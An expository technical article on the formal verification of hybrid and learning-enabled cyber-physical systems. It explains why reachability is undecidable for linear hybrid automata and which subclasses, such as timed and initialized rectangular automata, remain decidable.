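# Undecidability of reachability in linear hybrid systems and the verification of learning-enabled cyber-physical systems

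## What is a hybrid system, and what is it to verify one?

In a cyber-physical system, such as a car (the usual example), computation interacts with a physical process. Krishna and Trivedi (2015), in *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, count 70 to 100 electronic control units in a premium car, among them an airbag controller that has 20 to 30 milliseconds to respond to a severe impact. They also list recalls that followed software faults, including one of 160,000 Toyota Priuses that could suddenly stall. A cyber-physical system is learning-enabled if at least one component, such as a controller or a module that interprets camera images, comes from machine learning.

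A hybrid system is a mathematical model that combines instantaneous changes, such as a software controller switching the brakes on or off, with smooth changes in quantities such as speed, temperature and pressure. Verifying one means proving that every behaviour of the model meets a stated requirement. Testing can't do that, since a model with real-valued variables usually has infinitely many behaviours and each test checks only one.

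### A water tank as a hybrid automaton

*What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) describes a tank whose water level depends on a valve. In one valve position the level falls at between 2 and 4 cm per second, and in the other it rises at between 1 and 3 cm per second. The rate may vary over time within its range, and the model assigns no probabilities to this variation.

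The tank needs a controller before there is anything to verify. *The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems* (Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues, 1995) gives a suitable design for a different tank, in which a monitor sends a signal when the water passes an upper or lower mark and the pump responds two seconds later. We can use the same design on the first tank, with marks at 10 and 20 cm to keep the arithmetic easy. The model has four modes and two variables, the level x in centimetres and a timer c in seconds.

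| Mode | Rate of x (cm/s) | Invariant | Jump to the next mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling | 1 to 3 | x ≤ 20 | at x = 20, set c to 0 |
| Filling, valve turning | 1 to 3 | c ≤ 2 | at c = 2 |
| Draining | −4 to −2 | x ≥ 10 | at x = 10, set c to 0 |
| Draining, valve turning | −4 to −2 | c ≤ 2 | at c = 2, back to Filling |

The timer runs at rate 1 throughout. This system is a hybrid automaton, a finite graph of modes with real-valued variables. Each mode has a flow, the law by which the variables evolve in that mode. Each edge, or jump, has a guard, which is the condition under which the automaton may take the edge (x = 20), and possibly a reset, which gives a variable a new value (c becomes 0).

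A guard permits a jump but does not force it. With the guard x = 20 alone, the water could rise past 20 while the automaton stayed in Filling forever. An invariant is a condition that must hold for as long as the automaton remains in a mode. Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi, in *HyTech*, use invariants to force a switch. Since x ≤ 20 must hold in Filling and the level there always rises, the automaton must jump at the moment the water reaches 20.

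A state consists of a mode and a value for each variable. A run is a sequence of states that begins in an initial state and proceeds by flows and jumps. Suppose the tank starts in Filling at 12 cm. Runs from this state can have different rates. In one run, the water rises at 2 cm/s for four seconds and reaches 20 cm, where the system jumps. The water rises at 3 cm/s during the two-second delay, reaching 26 cm, and then drains at 4 cm/s to 10 cm. Another 8 cm drains while the valve turns, leaving 2 cm when filling resumes.

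There are uncountably many such runs, many of them along curves, but it is enough to consider straight lines. If a curve with rates between 1 and 3 leads from level x to level y in t seconds, then so does a straight line with a constant rate in that range. The flow is therefore possible exactly when (y − x)/t lies between 1 and 3. This turns questions about continuous motion into questions about linear inequalities, which a computer can handle.

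The definition of a run also allows behaviour that no physical object shows. Krishna and Trivedi model a bouncing ball that keeps a fixed fraction of its speed at each impact. By their formula, a ball that falls from 10 metres and keeps half its speed bounces infinitely many times in about 4.3 seconds, and the run never gets past that moment. Such runs are called Zeno runs, and they complicate analysis. The tank has none, because every cycle includes four seconds of waiting for the valve.

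### Reachability and safety

The reachability problem is to decide whether some run of a system leads from a given set of initial states to a given set of target states. A system is safe if it can't reach any bad state, so we can check safety by taking the bad states as targets; the system is safe exactly when the answer is no. In the tank example, a state is bad if the level is below 1 cm or above 30 cm. The tank is unsafe if some run leads from an initial state to a bad one, and safe otherwise.

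A single run can show that a bad state is reachable, but a proof of safety has to cover every run.

The tank is easy to verify. The water rises from 12 cm to 20 cm, then another 2 to 6 cm during the two-second delay, so draining begins between 22 and 26 cm. The water then falls to 10 cm, and another 4 to 8 cm during the second delay, so filling resumes between 2 and 6 cm. The level rises to 20 cm again, and the cycle repeats. Every run stays between 2 and 26 cm, so the tank is safe.

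The same calculation works as a general procedure, which Henzinger and colleagues call symbolic execution. It starts with the set of initial states and repeatedly adds every state that one flow or jump can reach. It stops when the set contains a target state or when a round adds nothing new.

### Two meanings of "linear"

The phrase "linear hybrid system" has two meanings in the literature, so it is easy to misread results about one as results about the other. Fehnker's lecture slides call this ambiguity the "main source of confusion in hybrid systems".

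In a linear hybrid automaton, linear inequalities define the invariants, guards, resets and rates. The inequalities on the rates cannot involve the current values of the variables. For example, they can require that a tank's level rise at 1 to 3 cm/s, or that a second tank gain whatever the first loses per second. Alur and colleagues use "linear hybrid system" in this sense, for models in which each variable has a constant rate in each mode.

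Control engineers, by contrast, call a system linear if its rate of change is a linear function of its current state and input, ẋ = Ax + Bu, where x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change, u is the input, and A and B are fixed matrices. A tank that leaks in proportion to its depth, say ẋ = −0.2x, is linear in this sense. Its level falls exponentially, more slowly as the tank empties, and no linear hybrid automaton can express that law exactly. *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Chen and Sankaranarayanan, uses "linear hybrid systems" to mean automata with an equation of this type in every mode. "Hybrid system with linear dynamics" is a clearer name for these.

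The decidability and undecidability theorems of Alur and colleagues and of Henzinger and colleagues concern constant-rate hybrid systems, which the verification tool HyTech also handles. The tools SpaceEx and Hylaa handle hybrid systems with linear differential equations. Chen and Sankaranarayanan report analyses of such systems with hundreds of variables, mostly over a finite period.

A constant rate is the special case of ẋ = Ax + Bu in which A is zero, so if no algorithm can handle constant rates with a given kind of guard and reset, none can handle linear differential equations with the same guards and resets. However, algorithms for constant rates don't carry over to linear differential equations, so HyTech cannot analyze the leaking tank without modification to the model.

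### Yes-or-no answers and numbers

Boolean verification answers yes or no to whether a system meets a requirement, such as whether the tank's level always stays between 1 and 30 cm. Quantitative verification returns a number, such as a probability of failure, a cost or a margin of safety. For the same tank, it can determine how slow the valve may be before the tank becomes unsafe. With a delay of d seconds, the level can fall to 10 − 4d cm and rise to 20 + 3d cm. As d increases, the level reaches the lower limit first, at d = 2.25. The tank therefore tolerates a delay of up to 2.25 seconds, which leaves the two-second valve a margin of 0.25 seconds. A designer would surely want to know this margin, which a Boolean answer does not give.

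HyTech answers questions like this one automatically. In one example, a sensor detects an approaching train and a controller lowers the gate, which must be down before the train is within 10 metres of the crossing. The controller waits five time units on a clock that may run 10 percent slow, so closing can take 5/0.9 time units, and the train travels up to 50 metres per time unit. Using HyTech, Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi find that the gate closes in time if and only if the sensor is more than 287 7/9 metres from the crossing.

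Calculating probabilities requires a richer model. The tank's rates lie in bands, and a band does not specify how likely each rate is, so the probability of an overflow can't be determined until someone supplies a distribution. Krishna and Trivedi mention probabilistic extensions of hybrid automata for unreliable sensors and uncertain delays, and priced extensions for resource consumption.

### What an algorithm can settle

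A problem is decidable if some algorithm halts with the correct answer on every instance, and undecidable if no such algorithm exists. Semi-decidability is weaker than decidability. A problem is semi-decidable if some algorithm halts on every yes-instance but may run forever on a no-instance.

Reachability for linear hybrid automata is at least semi-decidable, because each round of symbolic execution is computable and, if a target state is reachable, some round will find it. If the target is not reachable, the rounds may never stop adding states. For example, if the tank has a third variable that measures total time since it was switched on, every round reaches later times than the one before, and the computation never ends, although the water does nothing new. Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi had this problem with a thermostat model that includes such a clock. They capped the clock at 60 minutes,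 and HyTech then finished after 73 rounds.

Reachability is undecidable for linear hybrid automata in general, so no algorithm can finish with a correct answer for every automaton in the class. A particular automaton may still be simple to settle, as the tank was.

Safety is not even semi-decidable, meaning that no procedure can prove every safe automaton safe, even with unlimited time. Symbolic execution halts on every unsafe automaton. If a procedure also halted with a proof on every safe one, running the two in parallel would decide reachability, which is impossible.

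A verification method is sound if it never calls an unsafe system safe, and complete if it proves every safe system safe. Suppose a method ignores the exact valve delay and allows any delay up to three seconds. For the tank, it finds levels down to −2 cm and reports that it cannot prove safety. The method is sound because it considers every real behaviour, along with some that cannot occur, but it is not complete because it fails to prove safety for a tank that is in fact safe. A method that answers "safe" for every system is complete but not sound. No algorithm is both sound and complete for linear hybrid automata, and nearly all practical tools give up completeness.

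### Reductions and two-counter machines

The standard way to prove that no algorithm solves a problem is a reduction. A reduction starts with a problem P that is already known to be undecidable and gives a mechanical way to turn each instance of P into an instance of the new problem with the same answer. An algorithm for the new problem would then solve P too, so no such algorithm exists. The translation must go from P to the new problem, not the reverse.

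For hybrid systems the old problem is usually the halting problem for two-counter machines. A two-counter machine is a program with two counters, each of which holds a non-negative integer and starts at 0. In the version of Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, INC(i) adds one to counter i, and DEC(i) subtracts one, unless the counter is at 0 already. JZ(i, n) jumps to line n if counter i is zero and otherwise moves on to the next line. STOP ends the program. Here is one with three lines:

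```
0: INC(0)
1: JZ(1, 0)
2: STOP
```

Line 0 raises counter 0 to 1. Because counter 1 is zero, line 1 jumps back to line 0, which raises counter 0 to 2, and so on. Nothing changes counter 1, so the program never reaches line 2. If line 1 were JZ(0, 0) instead, the test would fail because counter 0 holds 1 after the first increment, and the program would stop after two steps.

It is easy to see what these two programs do, but no algorithm can tell for every two-counter machine whether it halts, because two counters are enough, with a suitable encoding, to imitate any computer program. The problem is semi-decidable, since one can run the machine and wait for it to halt.

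A two-counter machine is useful here because a hybrid automaton has to simulate only two numbers, a line number and three operations. Henzinger and colleagues store the line number in the automaton's mode and the two counters in two of its clocks, and they construct the automaton so that it reaches a certain mode exactly when the machine halts.

### A neural network in the loop

A neural network can replace the tank's switching controller. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the activation function that maps y to max(y, 0), so it replaces negative numbers with zero. Neurons are grouped into layers, and a ReLU network is a chain of layers in which each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The last layer often omits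 the ReLU. The weights and biases are set by training and stay fixed during verification.

Suppose a network reads the tank's level x once a second and sets the rate u of a pump. Two ReLU neurons and an output will do:

- h = max(0, 10 − 0.5x)
- g = max(0, 4 − h)
- u = 4 − g

The pump runs at its full rate of 4 cm/s when the water is below 12 cm and is off above 20 cm. In between, its rate falls linearly. If the drain removes 3 cm every second, the next level is x + u − 3, so a tank that starts at 20 cm goes to 17, 15.5 and 14.75, approaching 14. The network switches between three linear rules, depending on which of its ReLUs output zero, although it has no modes or guards. Larger networks may have an enormous number of such rules.

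The general arrangement, a neural-network control system, consists of a network N and the thing it controls, called the plant P (here the tank). In each round, N computes an input u = N(x) from the current state x, and the next state is P(x, u). The reachability problem is to decide whether some initial state leads into the target set after some number of rounds. Schilling and Zimmermann observe only the states at the end of each round. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023), the plant instead follows a differential equation ẋ = f(x, u) between control steps, which is closer to how a digitally controlled vehicle behaves.

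The plant can make the problem undecidable if its own dynamics are rich enough, and the network can do so even if the plant only returns the network's output as the next state. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) takes this as given and aims for a sound approximation of the reachable states over a fixed stretch of time. If the approximation contains no bad state, the system is safe for that long. If it does contain one, either the system is unsafe or the approximation is too coarse.

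## Why can no algorithm decide reachability for linear hybrid automata?

Reachability is undecidable for general linear hybrid automata because they can simulate any two-counter program. The automaton has one mode for each line of the program and two variables, x and y, that have rate 0 in every mode. INC(0) becomes a jump with the reset x := x + 1. DEC(0) becomes two jumps, one with the guard x ≥ 1 and the reset x := x − 1, the other with the guard x = 0 and no reset. JZ(0, n) becomes a jump to the mode for line n with the guard x = 0, and a jump to the next line's mode with the guard x ≥ 1. The instructions for counter 1 do the same with y. The automaton can reach the mode for STOP exactly when the program halts, so an algorithm that decided reachability would also decide whether two-counter programs halt. No algorithm can do that, by a 1967 proof that Mitra, in *Reachability analysis*,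 credits to Marvin Minsky.

Reachability is undecidable even for automata without jumps that add exactly 1 to a variable, which are ordinary in software but strange for a water level or a temperature. Henzinger and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 4.1 for automata in which every variable except one is a clock, which runs at rate 1 in every mode. The remaining variable, z, runs at rate k₁ or k₂, depending on the mode, and the result holds for any two different rational numbers k₁ and k₂. The automaton has a single initial state, in which every variable is 0, and a jump can reset a variable only to 0. Guards compare variables with constants, never with each other, and every variable stays within a bounded range.

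Henzinger and colleagues chose some of these restrictions with earlier positive results in mind. Researchers had decided reachability in special cases by digitization, which replaces continuous time with discrete steps and works only if guards and invariants include their endpoints. The restricted automata meet this condition, so the theorem also rules out extending digitization to the whole class. Because all these automata are linear hybrid automata, reachability is undecidable for that larger class too.

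### A counter inside a running clock

A clock never stops, so it can't hold a fixed number. The construction therefore divides time into rounds, using a clock, a, that repeatedly runs from 0 to a constant W and jumps back to 0. Two more clocks, c and d, represent the program's counters, C and D, but only at the start of each round.

When k₁ > k₂ > 0, a counter value u corresponds to the clock value k₁ · (k₂/k₁)ᵘ. For example, with k₁ = 2, k₂ = 1 and W = 4, the counter values 0, 1, 2 and 3 become the clock values 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so an increment halves the clock value and a decrement doubles it. The counter's unbounded range fits between 0 and 2. A counter at 50 needs a clock value of about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is why some object that the proof depends on unlimited precision.

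The automaton must now keep a clock's value from one round to the next, and double or halve it, although its jumps can only reset variables to 0. Henzinger and colleagues prove three lemmas for this purpose.

### Keeping, copying and comparing values

The wrapping lemma shows how a clock can end a round of 4 time units with the value it had at the start. An invariant stops every clock from exceeding 4, and when a clock reaches 4, the automaton must take a jump that resets it to 0. If a clock c starts the round at x, it reaches 4 and resets after 4 − x time units, then climbs back to x in the remaining x time units. For example, if c starts at 0.25, it resets after 3.75 time units and is back at 0.25 when the round ends 0.25 time units later.

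The same is true of z if its upper limit is 4 times its current rate. At rate 2, z jumps to 0 when it reaches 8. If it starts the round at 0.5, it jumps after 3.75 time units and is back at 0.5 when the round ends.

By the assignment lemma, copying a value takes one more reset. Suppose c starts a round at x, and the jump that takes c from 4 to 0 also resets z. At that moment x time units of the round are left, so c finishes the round at x, while z, running at rate k, finishes at kx. The round has carried out the assignment z := k · c. The reverse assignment, c := z/k, works similarly. If z starts a round at y and runs at rate k, it reaches its limit with y/k time units left. If the jump at that limit also resets c, then c finishes the round at y/k.

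All the multiplication in the proof comes from copying c into z at one rate and back into c at the other. This copying works only because z keeps its value when its rate changes.

The equality lemma shows how to test whether two clocks are equal without a guard that compares them. For one round, the automaton replaces the separate jumps of c and d with a single jump, which requires c = 4 and d = 4 and resets both. If the clocks are equal, they reach 4 together and the round continues. If they differ, the larger one reaches 4 first and can't rise further. No jump is available, so the run can't continue.

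### The three instructions

At the start of a round, c is exactly 2 if the counter is 0 and at most 1 otherwise, so the zero test JZ needs no lemma. It becomes two jumps, one with the guard c = 2 and the other with the guard 0 ≤ c ≤ 1.

A decrement begins with this test, because DEC leaves a counter at 0 unchanged. If the counter is positive, two rounds follow. In the first, z runs at rate 2 and the automaton performs z := 2c. In the second, z runs at rate 1 and the automaton performs c := z. Here are the values just after each event as C is decremented from 3 to 2, with D at 1 throughout.

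| Time | Event | c | z | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | first round starts, z reset, rate of z is 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | d reaches 4 and jumps to 0 | 3.25 | 6 | 0 |
| 3.75 | c reaches 4; c and z jump to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | second round starts, rate of z is 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | d reaches 4 and jumps to 0 | 3.25 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 7.5 | z reaches 4; c and z jump to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | second round ends | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

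The first round sets z to 0.5 and the second sets c to 0.5, which stands for 2. The other counter's clock is back at its starting value of 1.

An increment uses the two rates in the opposite order. The automaton performs z := c with z at rate 1, and then c := z/2 with z at rate 2. When the counter goes from 2 to 3, z becomes 0.5 in the first round. It then needs 3.75 time units in the second round to reach its limit of 8, so c becomes 0.25. If c started the second round at 0.5, it would hit its limit of 4 before z reached 8, so in Mitra's version the automaton resets c at the start of that round, when its old value is no longer needed.

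All variables start at 0, so the automaton begins in a mode where c and d rise to 2, which represents both counters at 0. The next jump resets a and z and starts the first round. Each line of the program becomes a short chain of modes, except STOP, which becomes a single mode. Each chain ends with a jump to the first mode of the next line or, after a successful zero test, to the first mode of the line that JZ names.

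Mitra gives a seven-line program that multiplies 2 by 3. It sets C to 2, then repeatedly adds 3 to D and subtracts 1 from C until C is 0. The program performs ten increments and decrements in total, each taking the automaton 8 time units. If the tests take no time, the automaton reaches the STOP mode after 82 time units, with c = 2, which encodes C = 0, and d = 1/32, which encodes D = 6.

With these rates, the variables determine when each jump happens, so the automaton has essentially one run, which follows the program line by line. The run enters the STOP mode if and only if the program halts. An algorithm for reachability could therefore decide whether any given two-counter program halts, which is impossible.

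The tank in the previous section had rates that varied within a band, but reachability is undecidable even when the initial state, the rates and the times of the jumps are all known exactly, as they are here. We can compute where such a system will be after a million time units, but no algorithm can determine, for every automaton of this kind, whether the system will *ever* enter a given mode.

### One stopwatch is enough

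A stopwatch is a variable that runs at rate 1 in some modes and rate 0 in others. Engineers use stopwatches to model accumulated durations, such as the total time a processor has spent on a task. The encoding above fails for a stopwatch because k₂/k₁ would be 0. Henzinger and colleagues instead represent the counter value u by the clock value 2¹⁻ᵘ, which gives the same numbers 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

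Doubling c now takes three rounds. In the first, the automaton copies c into the stopwatch z. If c is 0.25, z also starts the second round at 0.25. The automaton stops z until c reaches 4, which takes 3.75 time units, and then lets it run for the remaining 0.25 of the round, so z finishes at 0.5. The third round copies z back into c.

Halving is harder because a stopwatch can add a duration to itself but has no obvious way to divide one. The automaton instead guesses half of c and checks the guess. To guess, it may reset an auxiliary clock b at any moment in a round, so b can start the next round with any value between 0 and 4. It then doubles b into another clock, b′, and uses the equality lemma to compare b′ with c. If they are equal, b is half of c and the automaton copies b into c; otherwise, the run gets stuck.

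The automaton now has infinitely many runs, and nearly all of them get stuck at the first increment, but reachability requires only that *some* run reach the target. The run with all the right guesses reaches the STOP mode exactly when the program halts. No other run can reach it, because a wrong guess never leads past the check.

This case settled the open question of whether algorithms for one stopwatch need strong additional conditions. Kārlis Čerāns had shown in 1992 that reachability is undecidable for clocks with three stopwatches, and several groups had found algorithms for one stopwatch under such conditions.

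When z's two rates have opposite signs, the automaton also has to shift the start of c's rounds. Suppose z can rise at rate 2 and fall at rate 1, and c starts at 0.25. The automaton first performs z := 2c, which sets z to 0.5. It then resets c and lets z fall. When z reaches 0, half a time unit later, c has reached 0.5. The automaton resets a at this moment to start a new round for c. The clock d then needs its own round clock, because its rounds no longer line up with c's. If the two rates are equal and opposite, halving a value again requires the automaton to guess.

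### Copies, comparisons and coupled rates

In all these constructions, z changes its rate without a reset. Reachability becomes decidable if every variable that changes its rate must be reset and no variable depends on another. Henzinger and colleagues prove three more theorems, each for a case where variables do depend on each other. Reachability is undecidable in all three cases, even if no variable's flow law ever changes.

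In Theorem 4.2, a jump can copy one variable's value into another. Reachability is then undecidable even if the automaton has only clocks and one variable with a constant rate other than 1. The proof takes a variable z that switches between rate 1 and a second rate, and replaces it with a clock z₁ and a variable z₂ that always runs at the second rate. Where z would have changed its rate, the automaton copies z₁ into z₂ or z₂ into z₁ and continues with the copy. The second rate may be 0, in which case z₂ is a memory cell that stores a number.

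In Theorem 4.3 the automaton can't copy one variable into another, but it can compare two variables in a guard or an invariant. It can therefore imitate copying b into a by resetting a at a guessed moment and later testing whether a = b. Alur and colleagues had used the same kind of guess in an earlier proof, with clocks at rates 1 and 2. To halve a value, they reset a fast clock and the clock that will hold the result at the same guessed moment, then check that the fast clock equals the original value at the end of the round. Their proof needed more than one fast clock, whereas Theorem 4.3 needs only one variable that isn't an ordinary clock. If all the variables are ordinary clocks, reachability stays decidable even with comparisons.

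The last of the three, Theorem 4.4, concerns rates that depend on each other. The automaton has three variables besides its clocks, and in every mode their rates satisfy 1 ≤ ż₁ ≤ ż ≤ ż₂ ≤ 2. The construction requires z to run at exactly 1 or exactly 2. These bounds alone don't guarantee that, so the automaton also checks the values of z₁ and z₂. To force the rate 1, it resets z₂ at the start of a round and later accepts only runs in which z₂ = 4 when a = 4. The rate of z₂ can't be below 1, so it must have been 1 for the whole round, and z, which is never faster than z₂, must have run at 1 too. To force the rate 2, the automaton resets z₁ instead and accepts only runs in which z₁ = 8 when a = 4.

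The linear hybrid automata of the previous section allow realistic constraints like ż ≤ ż₂, which could express that one tank never fills faster than another.

### Undecidability without any resets

In a system with piecewise-constant derivatives, variables change continuously, without instantaneous resets. A finite set of polyhedral regions divides the state space, and each region has one fixed velocity. A point moves in a straight line until it enters another region, then continues at that region's velocity. Asarin, Maler and Pnueli, in *Reachability Analysis of Dynamical Systems having Piecewise-Constant Derivatives*, motivate the model with a network of water containers, in which each combination of open and closed valves makes the water levels change at constant rates.

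In *On the Analysis of Dynamical Systems having Piecewise-Constant Derivatives*, Asarin, Maler and Pnueli give an algorithm for reachability in two dimensions and prove that the problem is undecidable in three or more. In the plane, a trajectory can't cross itself, which forces it into a repeating pattern of regions that an algorithm can analyze. In three dimensions, one part of a trajectory can pass over another. *On some relations between dynamical systems and transition systems*, a 1994 paper by Asarin and Maler, gives the general construction of a three-dimensional system of this kind that imitates any given Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

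A proof can use two stacks of zeros and ones instead of counters, since two stacks are enough to imitate any computer. A program can add (push) or remove (pop) a symbol only at the top of a stack. The symbols, read from the top down, are the digits of a binary fraction, so the stack 1, 0, 1 becomes 1/2 + 0/4 + 1/8 = 0.625. Pushing a symbol v changes the fraction r to (r + v)/2, and popping v changes it to 2r − v. Popping the 1 from this stack gives 0.25, which represents the remaining stack 0, 1.

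So the system must now halve and double numbers by geometry alone. Asarin and Maler give an example in *Achilles and the Tortoise Climbing Up the Arithmetical Hierarchy*. A point starts on the horizontal axis at distance x to the right of the origin and moves left at speed 1 and up at speed 1/2. It meets the vertical axis at height x/2, so a length x along one boundary becomes a length x/2 along another. Boundaries and velocities chosen in the same way carry out the pushes and pops.

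Each instruction gets its own block of regions. The trajectory enters the block at a position representing the stack and leaves at one representing the new stack. A block for popping has two exits, one for each symbol that may have been on top, and the choice of exit replaces the zero test. Further regions carry the trajectory through the third dimension to the next instruction's block. With two stacks, the obvious layout needs four dimensions, and Asarin and colleagues reduce this to three with considerable extra effort.

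### Half an algorithm

Reachability for linear hybrid automata is still semi-decidable, because symbolic execution can compute each round exactly and halts whenever the target is reachable. Alur and colleagues prove the exactness with a lemma about finite unions of polyhedra, which are the sets that linear inequalities can describe. The lemma states that if a set of states has this form, then so does the set of states reachable from it by one flow or one jump.

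The tank illustrates the lemma. It starts at 12 cm with its timer at 0 and fills at between 1 and 3 cm/s. If we let the timer run while the tank fills, a level y and a timer reading s are reachable by one flow if there is a duration t ≥ 0 such that s = t, 12 + t ≤ y ≤ 12 + 3t and y ≤ 20. Eliminating t leaves 12 + s ≤ y ≤ 12 + 3s, s ≥ 0 and y ≤ 20. The set contains infinitely many states, but a computer can store it as four inequalities. Elimination produces linear inequalities here because the bounds on the fill rate are constant. For the leaking tank of the previous section, it would produce exponential functions.

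If the target is unreachable, symbolic execution may never halt. The previous section's first example program raises counter 0 forever and never reaches its STOP line. In the corresponding automaton, c starts at 2 and keeps halving, so every round adds new states. A better procedure could detect a loop this simple, but no sound procedure can prove every safe automaton safe. As the previous section explained, running such a procedure alongside symbolic execution would decide reachability.

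This asymmetry between reachability and safety depends on the assumption that a run has finitely many steps. Asarin and Maler's definition allows a trajectory to cross infinitely many boundaries in finite time, as in the Zeno runs of the previous section. In their example, a point starts on the horizontal axis at distance x from the origin, circles the origin, and returns to the axis at distance x/2 after 2.5x time units. Each later circuit is half as large and takes half as long as the one before, so the point completes infinitely many circuits and reaches the origin after 5x time units.

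Asarin and Maler use this to get an answer for programs that never halt. They build a system that simulates a given system for one time unit, halves the scale, simulates it for half a time unit at the smaller scale, and so on. If the program halts, the trajectory reaches an accepting point. Otherwise it reaches the origin in finite time, having simulated the whole infinite computation. The construction adds three dimensions, so in six dimensions, whether a program never halts can be encoded as whether a trajectory reaches a point. Reachability for such systems is therefore not even semi-decidable, and it becomes harder still with more dimensions.

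### What the theorem leaves possible

Mitra concludes from the undecidability of reachability that automatic safety verification is "also impossible for this class of models". Asarin and colleagues similarly end their slides by writing that "we cannot answer anything" even when the continuous dynamics are trivial. They recommend asking weaker, approximate questions about systems with real differential equations.

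Both remarks are right about the class as a whole, but they don't necessarily hold for each automaton in it. The theorem rules out a single algorithm that gives the correct answer for every automaton. It doesn't identify any particular automaton whose answer can't be proved. For any one automaton, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer, and the difficulty is knowing which.

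How difficult that is varies enormously. The water tank takes a few lines of arithmetic. A much harder example starts with a two-counter program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive integers when n is greater than 2. The translation turns this program into an automaton with four variables, three of them clocks, that is safe if and only if the theorem is true. The automaton is safe, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove the theorem. No engineer would design such a system, and the automata that make the problem undecidable generally look more like this one than like a pump controller. An automaton from practice may still be hard, but belonging to an undecidable class isn't evidence that it will be.

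Tool builders have kept working on linear hybrid automata even though reachability for them is undecidable. In *Symbolic Analysis of Linear Hybrid Automata*, Frehse, Giacobbe and Zaffanella report that better ways to represent and compute with polyhedra considerably speed up safety checking.

Alur and colleagues show what is possible for a single automaton by analyzing a gas burner that sometimes leaks. Each leak lasts at most 1 second and is followed by at least 30 seconds without a leak. The burner must leak for no more than a twentieth of any period of at least 60 seconds. The model has a clock for the time in the current mode, a clock y for the total time, and a stopwatch z for the total time spent leaking. Theorem 4.1 rules out a general algorithm for automata with this combination of two clocks and a stopwatch.

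Yet the requirement, 20z ≤ y whenever y ≥ 60, has a short proof. Suppose counting starts when a leak begins. With one or two leaks, z is at most 2, so 20z is at most 40, which is less than y. With n leaks, where n is 3 or more, z is at most n and the pauses between leaks add up to at least 30(n − 1) seconds, so the total time y is at least 30(n − 1) + z. Since 19z ≤ 19n ≤ 30(n − 1), y is at least 20z.

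Symbolic execution from the initial state doesn't find this proof, because every additional leak produces new states and the rounds never end. In one analysis, Alur and colleagues recognize the pattern in the rounds and prove it by induction. Another analysis is fully automatic. It starts from the bad states and repeatedly adds every state from which one flow or jump leads into the set. The seventh round adds nothing new, and the set contains no initial state, so the burner is safe.

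## Which hybrid systems can be decided?

The undecidability proof stores a counter of any size in a single clock and multiplies the clock's value. The decidable classes of hybrid automata all prevent this by restricting the number of variables, how they change or what a jump can do to them. In several of these classes, an algorithm can sort the infinitely many states into finitely many groups and search the groups instead.

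### Timed automata

A timed automaton is a hybrid automaton whose only variables are clocks. Its guards compare clocks with constants, and its jumps reset them to constants. It can describe, for example, a network protocol with timeouts. Rajeev Alur and David Dill used a finite set of regions to show in 1994 that reachability is decidable for this class.

Suppose the constants are whole numbers and K is the largest. (A change in the unit of time removes any fractions.) Two states are in the same region if they have the same mode and agree on the following:

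- the whole-number part of each clock, and whether the clock is exactly at a whole number
- the order of the clocks' fractional parts

Once a clock is above K, its exact value no longer matters, because every guard treats all values above K alike.

The order of the fractional parts determines which clock reaches a whole number next. For example, y reaches 1 before x does from both (x, y) = (0.3, 0.7) and (x, y) = (0.1, 0.2). All states in a region therefore allow the same jumps and lead through the same sequence of regions as time passes. The algorithm can treat each region as one node of a finite graph, called a finite quotient.

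With two clocks and K = 1, each mode has 18 regions: four points, nine lines and five open areas. Suppose x and y start at 0, and a jump can reset x any number of times while y is below 1. Can x reach 1 while y is still below 1?

Without a reset, the clocks pass from x = y = 0 through 0 < x = y < 1 and x = y = 1, and then both exceed 1. A reset after the start leads to x = 0, 0 < y < 1. The clocks then pass through 0 < x < y < 1, y = 1 with x still below 1, y > 1 with x below 1, and x = 1 with y > 1, until both exceed 1 again. Another reset leads back to x = 0, 0 < y < 1, a region already found. The search ends with nine regions, which cover all of the automaton's infinitely many runs, with any number of resets. None of these regions has x = 1 and y < 1, so the answer is no.

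The number of regions per mode grows like n!·Kⁿ for n clocks and constants up to K. For ten clocks and constants up to 100, this is about 3.6 × 10²⁶. The algorithm can avoid listing them all by guessing a path one region at a time and storing only the current region, which takes on the order of a hundred bits here. A standard theorem shows that squaring the memory is enough to remove the guessing. Reachability for timed automata is therefore in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory polynomial in the input size. It is also PSPACE-complete, meaning at least as hard as every other problem in that class, so an algorithm that is fast on all timed automata is unlikely to exist.

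### Initialized rectangular automata

In a rectangular automaton, each constraint gives an interval for a single variable, such as 1 ≤ ẋ ≤ 3 or x ≤ 20. The variables are decoupled, so no guard compares two of them, no jump copies one into another, and no rate depends on another rate. The automaton is initialized if every jump that changes a variable's range of rates also resets that variable to a value from a fixed interval. Henzinger and colleagues prove that reachability is PSPACE-complete for initialized rectangular automata, as it is for timed automata.

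The water tank from the first section is rectangular but not initialized, because the jump to Draining changes the level's rate from between 1 and 3 cm/s to between −4 and −2 cm/s without resetting the level x. The two-second delay before this jump always starts at exactly 20 cm, so it can end at any level from 22 to 26 cm, whatever happened before. We can therefore let the jump reset x to any value between 22 and 26 without changing which states are reachable. The jump back to Filling can likewise reset x to any value between 2 and 6. With both resets, the model is initialized. This would fail for a second tank on the same valve, because that tank's level at the switch would depend on the whole history.

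The algorithm turns an initialized rectangular automaton with n variables into a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks. It first replaces each variable x with two variables, one for its lowest possible value and one for its highest. If the tank fills from 12 cm, the lower bound rises at 1 cm/s and the upper bound at 3 cm/s, so after two seconds they are at 14 and 18. If a jump with the guard x ≥ 16 is available then, the new automaton can take it because some levels in the range satisfy the guard, and it raises the lower bound to 16 to exclude the levels that don't. One run of the new automaton thus represents all runs of the old one that make the same jumps at the same times.

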